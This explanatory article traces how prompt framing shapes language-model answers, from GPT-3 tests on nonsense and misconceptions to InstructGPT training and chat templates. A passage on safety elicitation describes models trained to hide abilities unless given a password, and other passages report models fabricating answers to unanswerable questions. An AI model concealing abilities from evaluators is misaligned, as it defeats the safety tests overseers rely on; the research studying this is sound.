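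In Sabeti's tests, GPT-3 replied "yo be real" to 14 of 15 nonsense questions and to 2 of the 26 sensible questions that had knowable answers, so the reply was about 12 times as likely after nonsense. If a third of questions are nonsense, which is close to the share among Sabeti's examples, a question that gets this reply has roughly an 86% chance of being nonsense. If only 1 in 10,000 is nonsense, the chance is about 0.1%. At these rates, someone who used his prompt for 10,000 everyday questions, one of them nonsense, could expect GPT-3 to reject the nonsense one along with nearly 800 sensible ones.

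This doesn't prove that GPT-3 had no stronger evidence available. The prompt made "yo be real" easy to trigger, and 51 questions are too few to reveal a ratio in the thousands. Sabeti did include some closely matched questions. GPT-3 answered that a chicken has two eyes and a cow has two kidneys, but rejected the same questions about a foot and a pencil. Even here, GPT-3 may have only been rejecting words that seldom appear together, such as "kidneys" and "pencil". Davis's results fit this objection better, because GPT-3 rejected a meaningful question about Muses and planets, which also seldom appear together.

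The objection leaves out a second effect of the hint, which is to make the text more likely to call a question nonsense. It takes a confident answer as a sign that GPT-3 failed to notice the nonsense. But GPT-3 continues text, and in a quiz, a joke or a children's story, people often give absurd answers to questions they know are absurd. The objector replied that a model of human text still has to predict whether a person would protest. That is true, but the prediction depends on the frame. After Lacker's five serious answers, a protest was unlikely whatever the sixth question was. The hint therefore raises both the probability GPT-3 gives to a question being nonsense and the chance that the text will say so. None of these tests separates the two effects, so they can't settle the wider dispute over what a failure without a hint proves.

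### Hints that ask for the truth

A question about bonks has no answer that GPT-3 could have learned, so it makes one up. Other false answers repeat claims in its training text. Many people write that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, so that claim is a likely continuation when someone asks what happens if you smash a mirror. Lin and colleagues call such answers imitative falsehoods and wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA* to elicit them.

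They tried six frames on the largest GPT-3 model, at a temperature of zero:

- The question-answering frame was a version of OpenAI's standard prompt, with six solved examples. One of them asked for the square root of banana and gave the answer "I have no comment".
- The helpful frame used the same examples but opened with instructions to a Professor Smith. He was to take each question literally, avoid common myths and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain.
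- The harmful frame contained sample answers from a conspiracy theorist.
- The chat frame was a friendly exchange between two internet users.
- The blog frame presented the answer as part of a blog post.
- The last condition had no frame at all.

Lin and colleagues judged the answers by hand without knowing which prompt had produced them. They counted an answer as true if it asserted nothing false. Because "I have no comment" counted as true under this rule, they also recorded whether each answer was informative. The last column below is the difference between the two columns before it.

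| Frame | True | True and informative | True but uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 12.5% | 10.9% | 1.6% |
| Question answering | 20.4% | 18.2% | 2.2% |
| None | 28.9% | 23.4% | 5.5% |
| Blog post | 35.7% | 24.0% | 11.7% |
| Chat | 47.5% | 23.3% | 24.2% |
| Helpful | 58.1% | 21.4% | 36.7% |
| (A person with internet access) | 94% | 87% | 7% |

The helpful frame differs from the question-answering frame mainly in its instructions to Professor Smith. These instructions raised the share of true answers by almost 38 percentage points, but over nine tenths of that gain came from uninformative answers, such as "I have no comment". The share of answers that were both true and informative rose by only 3 points.

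For a user who might otherwise believe a myth, getting no answer is still better than getting a false one. The instructions cut false answers from about 80% to 42% without reducing the number of true answers overall. But they hardly ever replaced a myth with the truth, and many answers were still false, even though Professor Smith was supposed to answer only when completely certain. For example, GPT-3 wrote with this prompt that LSD can stay in the spinal fluid for up to two weeks.

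Permission to avoid answering had very little effect on its own here. The question-answering frame also allowed "I have no comment", but its only example of that reply followed an absurd question, and few of the test questions looked absurd. With this frame, GPT-3 gave true but uninformative answers to just 2% of the test questions. With the chat frame, which contained no hint, it gave such answers to 24%, perhaps because people chatting online often dodge questions. The helpful frame combined a professor role with instructions about certainty, so we can't tell from the scores how much the role contributed.

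The choice of questions also somewhat inflates the gap between the two frames. While writing the first 437 questions, Lin and colleagues tried them on GPT-3 with the question-answering frame and dropped those it consistently got right, which lowered that frame's score. On the other 380 questions, which they did not filter, the helpful frame's lead in average truth score shrinks from 38 points to 31, which is still large.

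A GPT-3 user later repeated part of the test on 200 of the questions, with text-davinci-002 as well as the base model. The user had fine-tuned two smaller GPT-3 models to judge the answers. The helpful frame again often led to the answer "I have no comment". The user also tried new hints, such as beginning the answer with "Let's gather all the relevant facts" or "According to". These raised the share of answers that were both true and informative only slightly, if at all.

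A request for a misleading answer did lower that share, though text-davinci-002 sometimes gave a misleading answer and then corrected it. When the user asked what "AD" means in the calendar, it answered "After Death", explained that this was misleading, and gave the correct Latin phrase, *anno Domini*. For most of the questions, a hint could make the answers worse or make the model withhold them, but couldn't make them much more informative without making them less truthful.

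### Nonsense and unanswerable questions in 2025 and 2026

Shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, users reported that it handled Hofstadter and Bender's questions without a hint. Later tests use subtler nonsense. BullshitBench, by Peter Gostev, has 100 questions that combine real technical terms from software, finance, law, medicine and physics in ways that make no sense. Its prompts don't tell the model to watch for nonsense. Three AI models judge whether each reply clearly rejects the question, objects but answers anyway, or accepts it.

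Arena, an organisation that compares AI models, published results for the second version in 2026. These are the shares of questions that some of the models clearly rejected:

| Model | Clear rejections |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% |

According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every company accepted nonsense at least half the time until late 2025, when Anthropic's Claude models began to reject most of it. Several of these companies have released stronger models since.

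The scores partly depend on a model's style of reply. An independent critique, *BullshitBench v2*, objects that the benchmark confuses this with noticing nonsense, because it rewards a flat refusal to engage. In a talk recorded by AI Engineer, Gostev gives the example of a Gemini model that wrote that a question, strictly speaking, made no sense, but answered anyway by explaining why the two things in it were good indicators of a company's engineering culture. The benchmark also has no sensible questions, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score. Sabeti's small test was better in this respect because it included questions that GPT-3 was supposed to answer.

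Many real questions are sensible but leave out essential information. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) give the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without mentioning the dog's weight. They tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some with false premises and some with no known answer. They also took mathematics problems and deleted everything before the final question.

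The models did almost perfectly on one set of questions with unknown answers, but almost never declined to answer a set of medical questions with missing details. Larger models were hardly better than small ones. The smaller *BSBench* (2025), which has 40 impossible questions, also found that models were far from perfect.

Training a model to reason can make it less likely to decline unanswerable questions. In *AbstentionBench*, which used models from 2024 and early 2025, Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models declined such questions 24% less often on average than the ordinary models they came from. Their written reasoning often expressed doubt or filled in the missing facts, but the final answer was still definite. Arena found the same tendency in several newer families of models, which detected less nonsense with reasoning switched on. Both suggest that training rewards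 a model for solving whatever problem it gets, so extra reasoning goes into building an answer.

Hints still help. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's question) describing when a model should not answer. With this prompt, both ordinary and reasoning models declined more unanswerable questions, but not many more answerable ones. The researchers doubt that it improves the models' reasoning about uncertainty. In a medical study, *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (2026), the stricter of two prompts similarly told models to leave the answer blank unless they were highly confident that one option was clearly correct.

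A model may also contain information that such a hint fails to bring out. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) looked for a pattern in the internal activity of two fairly small models that separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones. The pattern identified more than 80% of the unanswerable questions when it was found using the same dataset as the test. Prompts that gave the models the option to abstain identified fewer.

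The most recent study, *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), used engineering problems about beams and disks, some with flaws that made the task impossible. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash sometimes accepted these flaws when they had to work out a full answer. When the prompt asked only whether the task was feasible, Opus 5 rejected all 40 flawed problems and Gemini rejected all 20 it received. Much like Cammarata's 2020 prelude for GPT-3, the narrower question had the models judge a problem instead of solving it, but this time neither model rejected any valid problems.

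## Does a wrong answer to one prompt show that GPT-3 lacked the knowledge?

A wrong answer to one prompt does not show that GPT-3 lacked the knowledge, because it often answers the same question correctly under another prompt. A right answer may not show knowledge either, since the prompt may have supplied it or GPT-3 may have guessed. In the summer of 2020, people who had seen much the same completions disagreed sharply about what those completions proved.

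### Presence and absence

The essayist Gwern argues that "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". On this view, if GPT-3 gives a right answer that it could hardly have reached by luck, it must have the knowledge. A wrong answer doesn't show that it lacks the knowledge, because the prompt or the settings may be at fault, and nobody can try every prompt. Gwern therefore judges GPT-3 by whether any prompt gets the right answer.

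Gwern compares testing GPT-3 with a prompt to giving a child an IQ test. The psychologist has to check that the child speaks the language, isn't frightened and wants to try. A child can easily fail on purpose but is unlikely to do brilliantly by accident, so a low score from a child who dislikes the psychologist means little. Surveys have a similar problem. Some people tick a box saying they have had a fatal heart attack, but nobody concludes from this that they can't think. GPT-3 has no motive to fail, so the comparison holds only in that the score depends on something besides ability.

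Gwern asks critics to try several prompts, check their settings and look at where a completion goes wrong. In Brown and colleagues' tests, for example, GPT-3 did worse than chance on Word in Context, a task that involves judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Gwern reports that better prompts raised its score above 70%.

Wrong answers are evidence that GPT-3 lacks a piece of knowledge, but they can't prove it. Suppose each sensible prompt has a 70% chance of getting the right answer if GPT-3 has the knowledge. Five failures in a row then have a probability of 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, if it has the knowledge, and close to 100% if it doesn't. Someone who started with even odds should now be almost sure that it doesn't. This calculation assumes that the prompts fail independently. Five versions of the same confusing story are likely to fail for the same reason, so they are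 closer to one test than to five.

The model's probabilities can be more informative than its completions, because a wrong completion doesn't show whether the model came close to the right answer. Gwern tested GPT-3 on parity, the question of whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The model gave each of the two possible answers a probability of almost exactly 50%, however many solved examples the prompt contained. This is good evidence that GPT-3 lacked the ability, at least for prompts made of solved examples.

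### The glass of juice

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, and Ernest Davis made the best-known case against GPT-3 in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in MIT Technology Review in August 2020. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts.

One prompt describes you pouring a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly adding a teaspoon of grape juice. You sniff it, but you have a bad cold and can't smell anything. You are very thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead."

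Marcus and Davis wrote that GPT-3 seemed to treat grape juice as a poison, although shops sell the same mixture. They expected GPT-3's defenders to reply that a better prompt would fix this, and they gave one that did. It began with a statement that some of the actions described have serious consequences while others are fine, then repeated the story and offered two answers, "a. This is a dangerous mixture" and "b. This is a safe mixture". GPT-3 correctly chose b.

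Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis didn't accept a correct answer to a reworded prompt as evidence of knowledge, because "you have no way of knowing in advance" which wording will work. They argue that GPT-3 learns how people use words and nothing about the world. In their view, it ended a story about drinking cranberry juice mixed with grape juice with "You are now dead" because similar phrases often follow sentences like those in the story.

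A defender of GPT-3 could accept that last explanation. The prompt reads like a story with a twist coming, not a question about whether grape juice is harmful, and the cold is worth mentioning only if the smell would have been a warning. Gwern advises against irrelevant details because readers of human writing expect a detail to matter. GPT-3 was writing a cautionary tale, in which someone has to come to harm, and one of its completions even adds a moral after the death about making sure you know what you are drinking.

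That completion appears in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis's list of all 157 tests. They had also tried the story with other ingredients:

| Added to the cranberry juice | Ending at temperature 0 | Ending at temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Bleach | "You are in the hospital now." | You take two gulps, and it tastes OK |
| Suntan lotion | "You are in the hospital." | It tastes "kind of funny" |
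| Lubricant | "You are now in a hospital bed." | "The first sip is OK." |
| Grape juice | "You are now dead." | It tastes "a little funny", and your brother's expression makes you stop |

Marcus and Davis marked the three hospital endings as successes. But at temperature 0 the story ended badly with every ingredient, and worst with the only harmless one. GPT-3's right answer about bleach and its wrong answer about grape juice are therefore both weak evidence of what it knows. Gwern claims that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge, but this is true only if GPT-3 would be unlikely to give the same answer without the knowledge.

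### A control for the multiple-choice prompt

The multiple-choice prompt has a different weakness. It names the issue and allows only two answers, so a guess succeeds half the time. One right answer can at most double the odds that GPT-3 knew rather than guessed. The prompt is also missing from the list of 157 tests, so we don't know how many wordings were tried before it. If GPT-3 guessed independently each time, someone who tried five wordings would have a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of getting at least one right answer.

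GPT-3 might also have picked b for any drink. Zhao and colleagues found that it favours answers near the end of the prompt, and b was the last option.

Marcus and Davis report no proper control, which would keep the frame the same and change only the ingredient. If GPT-3 answered "safe" for grape juice and "dangerous" for bleach, the frame alone couldn't explain the difference. The tester should also swap the two options in half the runs. With ten ingredients, five of them harmful, a model that always answered "safe" would get five right, and one that guessed at random would get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts.

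Even a perfect score wouldn't answer their deeper objection, because GPT-3 could get one just by associating "bleach" with "dangerous". Varying the amount would be a harder test. A teaspoon of salt makes a drink unpleasant and a cupful can kill, so the ingredient's name alone wouldn't be enough to get both answers right.

Open questions make lucky guesses less likely. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, retried some of Marcus's earlier examples in a conversation where GPT-3 answered as the physicist Stephen Hawking. The prompt described him as a very smart man who answers clearly and correctly even when the questions are silly. Asked how many cookies there are on two plates with one cookie each, GPT-3 replied, "Two, of course." It handled all the examples well. This is better evidence of ability than one choice between a and b, but it comes from a single conversation.

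### Failures found through AI Dungeon

Marcus and Davis had no access to GPT-3, so they chose their questions with the help of AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a version of it. They dropped every question the game answered reasonably. Summers-Stay then ran the rest on GPT-3 itself, which solved half of them, according to Gwern. The list contains 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. Marcus and Davis call these totals "essentially meaningless" because they had designed the questions to be hard and then filtered them.

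Gwern considers the game a poor substitute because its developers had fine-tuned the model on text adventures and the game made hidden changes to the settings and the prompt. The first reply to a custom prompt also always came from the older GPT-2.

Some of the improvement would have happened anyway. If a model answers certain questions correctly half the time, and a tester retries only the ones it just got wrong, the model will get about half of those right on the second try. The failures in the article all came from GPT-3 itself, so the game's faults don't explain them.

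The settings made a large difference, however. Summers-Stay ran nearly all the prompts twice on the same model, once at a temperature of zero and once at 0.7. Going by the labels in the list, GPT-3 succeeded in 48 of 82 runs (59%) at zero and in 23 of 75 (31%) at 0.7.

An extra space at the end of a prompt caused one failure. The prompt described sixty potential jurors, of whom 38 were released, and GPT-3 responded with "Page 133" and then some contradictory numbers. Without the space, it correctly said that 22 jurors were left.

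In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander retested six of the prompts that GPT-3 had failed and got four right answers, one questionable one and one wrong one. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that retesting only failures could not reveal answers that had got worse. They ran 80 of their prompts on text-davinci-002, counted 40 successes, and called the change from 45% to 50% slight. But the 45% combines results from both temperatures, while the new runs were all at 0.7. The improvement is much larger when measured against the 31% from 2020, which is the closest comparison.

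Some answers got worse between 2020 and 2022. Asked how many frogs are on a log if there are six, two leave and three join, GPT-3 gave the correct answer, seven, in 2020 but answered "5" in 2022. The 2020 run used a temperature of zero and the 2022 run used 0.7, so the wrong answer may have been due to random sampling.

With the newer model, the juice stories came out differently. The drinker tasted the bleach and the lubricant at once and spat them out, while the grape juice would "probably be fine". The model's only mistake was to treat the suntan lotion as harmless. The prompts differed only in the ingredient, so these endings are some evidence that the model was using knowledge about the ingredients. The evidence is very limited, though, because there were only four prompts and each was run once.

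### Instructions that don't describe the task

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested whether a good prompt works because the model understands it as an instruction, as many people assume. They wrote instructions that a person could not usefully follow. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq" doesn't follow from "No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet".

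A good instruction was a question about whether the second sentence was true, beginning "Are we justified in saying that". A moderately misleading one was a question about something related, such as whether the second sentence was a paraphrase. An extremely misleading one was a question about whether the text was sports news, or whether it was in French. An irrelevant one was a remark about city zoning or fish stock. The last kind of prompt contained only the two sentences, with no instruction.

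Webson and Pavlick tested models from 235 million parameters up to the 175-billion-parameter davinci, and counted whichever of "yes" and "no" was more probable as the model's answer. The table shows median accuracy with 16 solved examples for davinci and two versions of T0, an open model that its developers had trained on hundreds of written instructions. Webson and Pavlick put the examples in davinci's prompt but trained the T0 models on them.

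| Instruction | GPT-3 (davinci) | T0 | T0++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 65.3% | 79.4% | 83.2% |
| Moderately misleading | 65.0% | 79.4% | 81.6% |
| Extremely misleading | 61.7% | 74.0% | 80.5% |
| Irrelevant | 61.0% | 79.1% | 82.7% |
| None | below 50% | 69.9% | 75.1% |

For GPT-3, only the drop without any instruction was statistically significant. With no examples, T0++ scored 78% when the prompt asked whether the text was grammatical, the same as with a proper instruction. All the sentences were grammatical, so it would have scored 52.7% if it had been judging grammar.

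These results fit the idea that a prompt is evidence about what comes next, and count against the idea that GPT-3 needed to understand the instruction. After 16 pairs of sentences, each followed by a correct "yes" or "no", the task is fairly clear regardless of the words in between. Those words still matter, since the score fell to chance without them. Part of their effect may come from punctuation. When Webson and Pavlick removed the quotation marks and question marks from the irrelevant prompts, the scores of T0 and a smaller model fell substantially. They didn't report this test for GPT-3.

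The GPT-3 result has limits. A score of 65% is not far above chance, so a good instruction had little room to show an advantage. Each prompt had only one run because of the cost. GPT-3 also often gave "yes" a higher probability than "no" but "Yes" a lower probability than "No", so a tester who capitalized the words could have recorded the opposite answer.

In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) found that people ignored irrelevant instructions and judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, much as the models did. Webson and Pavlick, both part of this team, had earlier assumed that people would do badly. When the instruction was a complaint about Middle English grammar, people scored 79% and four newer models scored between 67% and 83%. Doing well despite an irrelevant instruction is therefore not evidence that a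 model lacks human-like understanding.

People and most of the models did respond differently to misleading instructions. When asked whether two sentences meant the same, people answered that question, while the models tended to keep judging whether one sentence followed from the other. GPT-4 was closer to people overall, but not on this prompt. However, the people in this study saw no solved examples. Someone who had just read 16 answers that didn't address the question might have ignored it too, so we can't tell from this study how people would compare with GPT-3 in the 2021 test.

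### Ability, reliability and finding the prompt

Gwern was partly arguing about different claims than Marcus and Davis were. One claim is that GPT-3 can produce the right answer under some prompt that doesn't give the answer away. Another is that it does so reliably, across repeated runs and similar questions. A third is that a user who doesn't already know the answer can find such a prompt. The same result can support one claim and count against another.

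| Result | Can GPT-3 do it? | Does it do it reliably? | Can a user find the prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word in Context rises from below chance to over 70% | Yes | Only partly | By trial, with known answers |
| GPT-3 calls the grape juice safe when given two options | Weak evidence | Not tested | Doubtful |
| Success falls from 59% to 31% at a higher temperature | Yes, for many questions | No | A low temperature is an easy rule |
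| An extra space ruins the jury answer | Yes | No | Hard, since the space is invisible |
| Irrelevant instructions score about as well as good ones | Somewhat better than chance | Wording matters little, given 16 examples | Fairly easy |

The underestimated translation scores also support the claim about ability. Another of Webson and Pavlick's results supports Marcus and Davis's point about finding the prompt. When they gave GPT-3 no solved examples, Webson and Pavlick could match Brown and colleagues' score on the sentence task only by copying the published prompt exactly. GPT-3 did no better than chance with every other instruction they tried, including sensible ones. Webson and Pavlick suspected that Brown and colleagues had chosen the prompt because it scored well.

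Gwern's argument about ability is more convincing. Marcus and Davis wrote that GPT-3 never infers anything about the world, and a few failures under one wording can't establish that. Their argument about using GPT-3 for advice is stronger, because someone who doesn't know whether a drink is safe can't choose between two prompts by checking which gives the right answer.

A user can choose a frame by testing it on questions with known answers, then use it for new ones, so the remark that nobody can know in advance which wording will work is too strong. How well this works depends on how similar the new questions are to the tested ones, and the user has to measure it on questions that were not used to choose the frame.

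### Elicitation in the testing of later models

Finding the prompt and settings that bring out a model's abilities is now called elicitation. It matters especially in safety testing, where a careless prompt makes a model look safer than it is. A developer may want to show that a model can't help with a cyberattack, for example, but Gwern thought sampling could never prove that kind of absence.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) set out its method in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* in July 2025. According to AISI, techniques such as better prompts, access to tools and choosing the best of several answers can improve results as much as using five to twenty times more training compute. AISI calls the work "part science, part craft". In its checklist, it asks researchers to fix obvious failures, exhaust the promising prompt techniques, keep test questions from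 leaking into the design of the prompt and report techniques that didn't help.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) tested methods for eliciting hidden abilities from language models. The researchers trained models to reveal certain abilities only when given a password, then tried to bring these out without it. Since they knew the abilities were there, any failure was a failure of the method. Fine-tuning worked best, but with an ordinary model, a tester may not be able to tell whether fine-tuning has revealed an ability or taught a new one.

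Since nobody can try everything, some developers decide how much to try based on what an attacker could do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, which calls for fine-tuning, prompt optimisation and tools, with resources scaled to those of the attackers the developer is worried about. The aim is then to find out whether a particular kind of attacker could find a prompt that works, rather than whether one exists. The review scores the policy at 75% on this point and calls for more detail about the resources it assumes attackers have.

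*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". NIST asked for comments on a draft guide in early 2026. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026) recommends that evaluators run elicitation experiments, among other steps.

Papers that evaluate language models often leave out details a reader would need to judge whether a wrong answer reflects the model or the test setup. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 such papers. They argue that unless a paper describes how the model was prompted and configured, its claim about what the model can do is only a claim about one test configuration. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested. Among the full papers on reasoning models, only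 21.2% stated whether reasoning was on or off. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the tests, so they can't say how many of the reported failures a better prompt or setting would have reversed.

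## What changed when models were trained to follow instructions?

After instruction training, models usually continued a bare question with an answer, so users no longer had to find a frame that produced one. A good frame could achieve part of this without instruction training, and researchers have since measured how much. Chatbots still put a frame around every question, but the software adds it and the user rarely sees it.

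### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

OpenAI called its instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3 InstructGPT. It hired about 40 contractors to write and judge answers, mostly to prompts that customers had typed into the Playground for earlier versions of these models. For the very first version, the contractors also had to write the requests, because people seldom gave the original GPT-3 plain instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes three steps:

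1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict those answers. This used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine completions of the same prompt from best to worst. OpenAI used rankings for 33,000 prompts to train a smaller model, the reward model, which gives any completion a score.
3. GPT-3 wrote completions for 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted GPT-3's parameters to make high-scoring completions more likely.

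The reward model's scores are predictions about the contractors' choices. If completions A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(a contractor prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

When two answers have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being the one a contractor prefers. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. During training, OpenAI adjusted the reward model to give a higher probability to the choices the contractors had made.

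In the last step, GPT-3 could have learned to write strange text that the reward model happened to overrate. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty from the score:

r(x, y) − β log(π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x))

Here x is the prompt and y the completion. π_new is the probability the model now assigns to the completion, π_old is the probability it assigned after the first step, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A completion that has become far more probable since the first step needs a much higher score to offset the penalty. OpenAI also mixed in some of the original next-token training, because without it the model got worse at tasks such as translating French. The whole procedure took less than 2% of the computing used for GPT-3's original training.

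InstructGPT attempted tasks that GPT-3 often did not. Given the French request for a story about a time-travelling frog, it wrote the story instead of more assignments. It also explained the variable in the computer program, although its explanation wasn't quite correct.

It also made a new kind of mistake. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several theories and attributed them to experts. When asked about the cannonball and the pumpkin, it wrote that nobody could accurately predict the result, then listed some possibilities. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the training prompts contained few false premises, and that contractors had rewarded cautious answers too much.

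### How much a frame achieved without training

Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time (±3 points). When OpenAI gave GPT-3 a few-shot prompt meant to make it follow instructions, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 71% of the time (±4 points).

Two of the researchers held a competition to find the frame. Each spent an hour with GPT-3 and submitted their two best frames. The winning frame was the one whose completions got the highest scores from the reward model.

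The reward model's formula converts win rates into point leads, which gives a rough estimate of how much this frame helped. InstructGPT's 85% win rate against plain GPT-3 corresponds to a lead of about 1.7 points, and its 71% win rate against GPT-3 with the frame corresponds to about 0.9. The frame therefore closed nearly half of the gap. This estimate assumes that the contractors' preferences fit a single scale, and the margins of error allow anything from about a quarter to almost two thirds.

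Half may underestimate what frames could do. The researchers used one frame for every kind of request, from poems to summaries, and spent only a few hours looking for it. A user with a particular task could have tailored the frame to it. Still, even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the framed GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

The kind of training mattered too. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, such as classification and question answering. The resulting models performed only about as well as GPT-3 with the few-shot frame. Such tasks made up less than a fifth of customers' requests, and more than half were for open-ended writing or ideas.

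Training also improved accuracy somewhat where hints had not. On *TruthfulQA*, the test of common misconceptions, telling GPT-3 to avoid myths had mostly made it decline to answer. According to the InstructGPT paper's summary, InstructGPT gave answers that were both true and informative about twice as often as GPT-3, though the paper's results section describes the improvement as small.

### Training a role prompt into the model

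A few months before OpenAI published these results, researchers at Anthropic, another AI company, had turned a base model into an assistant using only a long role prompt. Their prompt, described in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), contained 4,600 words of invented conversations, 14 in all, between a human and an AI assistant that was always polite, helpful and accurate. They put a user's question at the end, so the most likely continuation was a reply from the same character.

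The character had qualities that the conversations in the prompt didn't show. For example, the model often avoided helping with harmful requests, even though none of the conversations included a refusal. A familiar name or situation in a GPT-3 prompt similarly brings in its other associations. Answers got worse when the prompt contained only one conversation. Askell and colleagues didn't ask people to judge the model without any prompt, because it probably wouldn't have kept to the conversation format or stopped at the end of its turn.

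A prompt this long is inconvenient. It used up well over half of the 8,192 tokens the model could process at once, and the model had to process it again for each conversation. The researchers therefore trained its effect into the parameters, which they called context distillation:

1. Take a passage X from a large collection of ordinary text.
2. Put the 14 conversations, C, in front of it and record the probabilities that the original model gives for each next token.
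3. Train a copy of the model to give the same probabilities for X when C is absent.

The training reduces the quantity

L(θ) = D_KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X))

where p₀ is the original model and p_θ the copy. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first, and is zero when they match. Suppose the original model would begin an answer to some bare question 25% of the time, and 80% of the time after the 14 conversations. Distillation moves the copy's figure from 25% towards 80%, with no conversations in the prompt.

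Ordinary fine-tuning on the conversations would make a model more likely to produce similar text, whereas distillation trains it to continue any text as if the conversations came before it in the prompt. Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with this list in its prompt predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the list becomes more likely to produce such lists, but it doesn't predict 64 at the start of a new text.

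People preferred the model with the visible prompt to the distilled model about 53% of the time, so the distilled model had kept nearly all of the prompt's effect. In practice, it was a GPT-style base model with a permanent role prompt. Askell and colleagues warned that such a model might only imitate honesty, for example by implying that it could book a flight because an assistant in a text might do so.

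Later evidence suggests that assistants trained in other ways also draw on characters from the original training text. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identified a direction in the internal activity of two tuned models that corresponds to their assistant character. When the researchers strengthened the same direction in the matching base models and had them complete descriptions of themselves, the models tended to describe themselves as helpful kinds of people. Tuning later added the association with being an AI.

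### The frame around a chatbot's question

Someone who types a question into a chatbot doesn't see the whole prompt. The software inserts the question into a chat template, a fixed layout that marks who is speaking. A typical prompt begins with a system prompt, in which the developer describes the assistant and its rules. It then has a marker for the user's turn, the question, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues the text from there, as GPT-3 did after "A:". The system prompt serves the same purpose as the prelude that Cammarata recommended for conversations with GPT-3.

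Unlike "Q:" and "A:", the markers don't occur in ordinary web text, so a base model has learned nothing about them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that they are special tokens, vocabulary entries that the developer reserves for structure. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says one developer left its markers at random starting values until a later stage of training. In the larger of two models, their sudden appearance made training unstable. The developer fixed this by giving each marker the average value of the word pieces in its name, followed by a short warm-up. Once a model has learned such a marker, that marker is much clearer evidence than "A:", which can also appear in a joke or an exam.

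Without its template, a model trained to follow instructions can answer much like its base model. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, put questions about inner experience to OLMo 2, an open model with about a billion parameters. The finished assistant referred to itself as an AI in 33.8% of its completions with the template and 5.2% without it, compared with 1.8% for the base model. When asked about its inner life in a plain "Q:" and "A:" prompt, the assistant claimed to have one 8.0% of the time with the template and 32.4% without it, close to the base model's 30.0%. The model is small and the questions cover only one subject, so these figures may not apply to large commercial assistants.

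Training can do more than teach a model to play the assistant after a certain marker. It can also carry the assistant's preferences into the model's predictions of the user's words, even though developers usually train the model to predict only the assistant's. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) describes a test in which the user offers two tasks, one of them harmful, and a coin flip decides between them. The model has to predict how the user reports the flip. The base version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the coin as fair, but the tuned version gave substantially more probability to the result that led to the harmless task. The same effect appeared in open models.

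### Can a few examples replace the training?

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, argued that tuning mostly changes a model's style. They had tuned models answer 1,000 requests, then checked at each token what the matching base model would have written next. In their main comparison, between the base and tuned versions of Meta's Llama 2, the tuned model's choice was the base model's most probable token 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The differences were mostly in words such as "However" and "Thank" and in warnings and refusals, and were concentrated near the start of an answer.

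This comparison makes the base model look more like an assistant than it is. At each step, the base model continued an answer that the tuned model had begun, and the first words of an answer restrict what follows more than any other part of a frame. Lin and colleagues found that "Thank you for asking! The" was enough to get a fluent answer from a base model. A few different tokens can also change an answer greatly if one of them is "not" or the first digit of a number.

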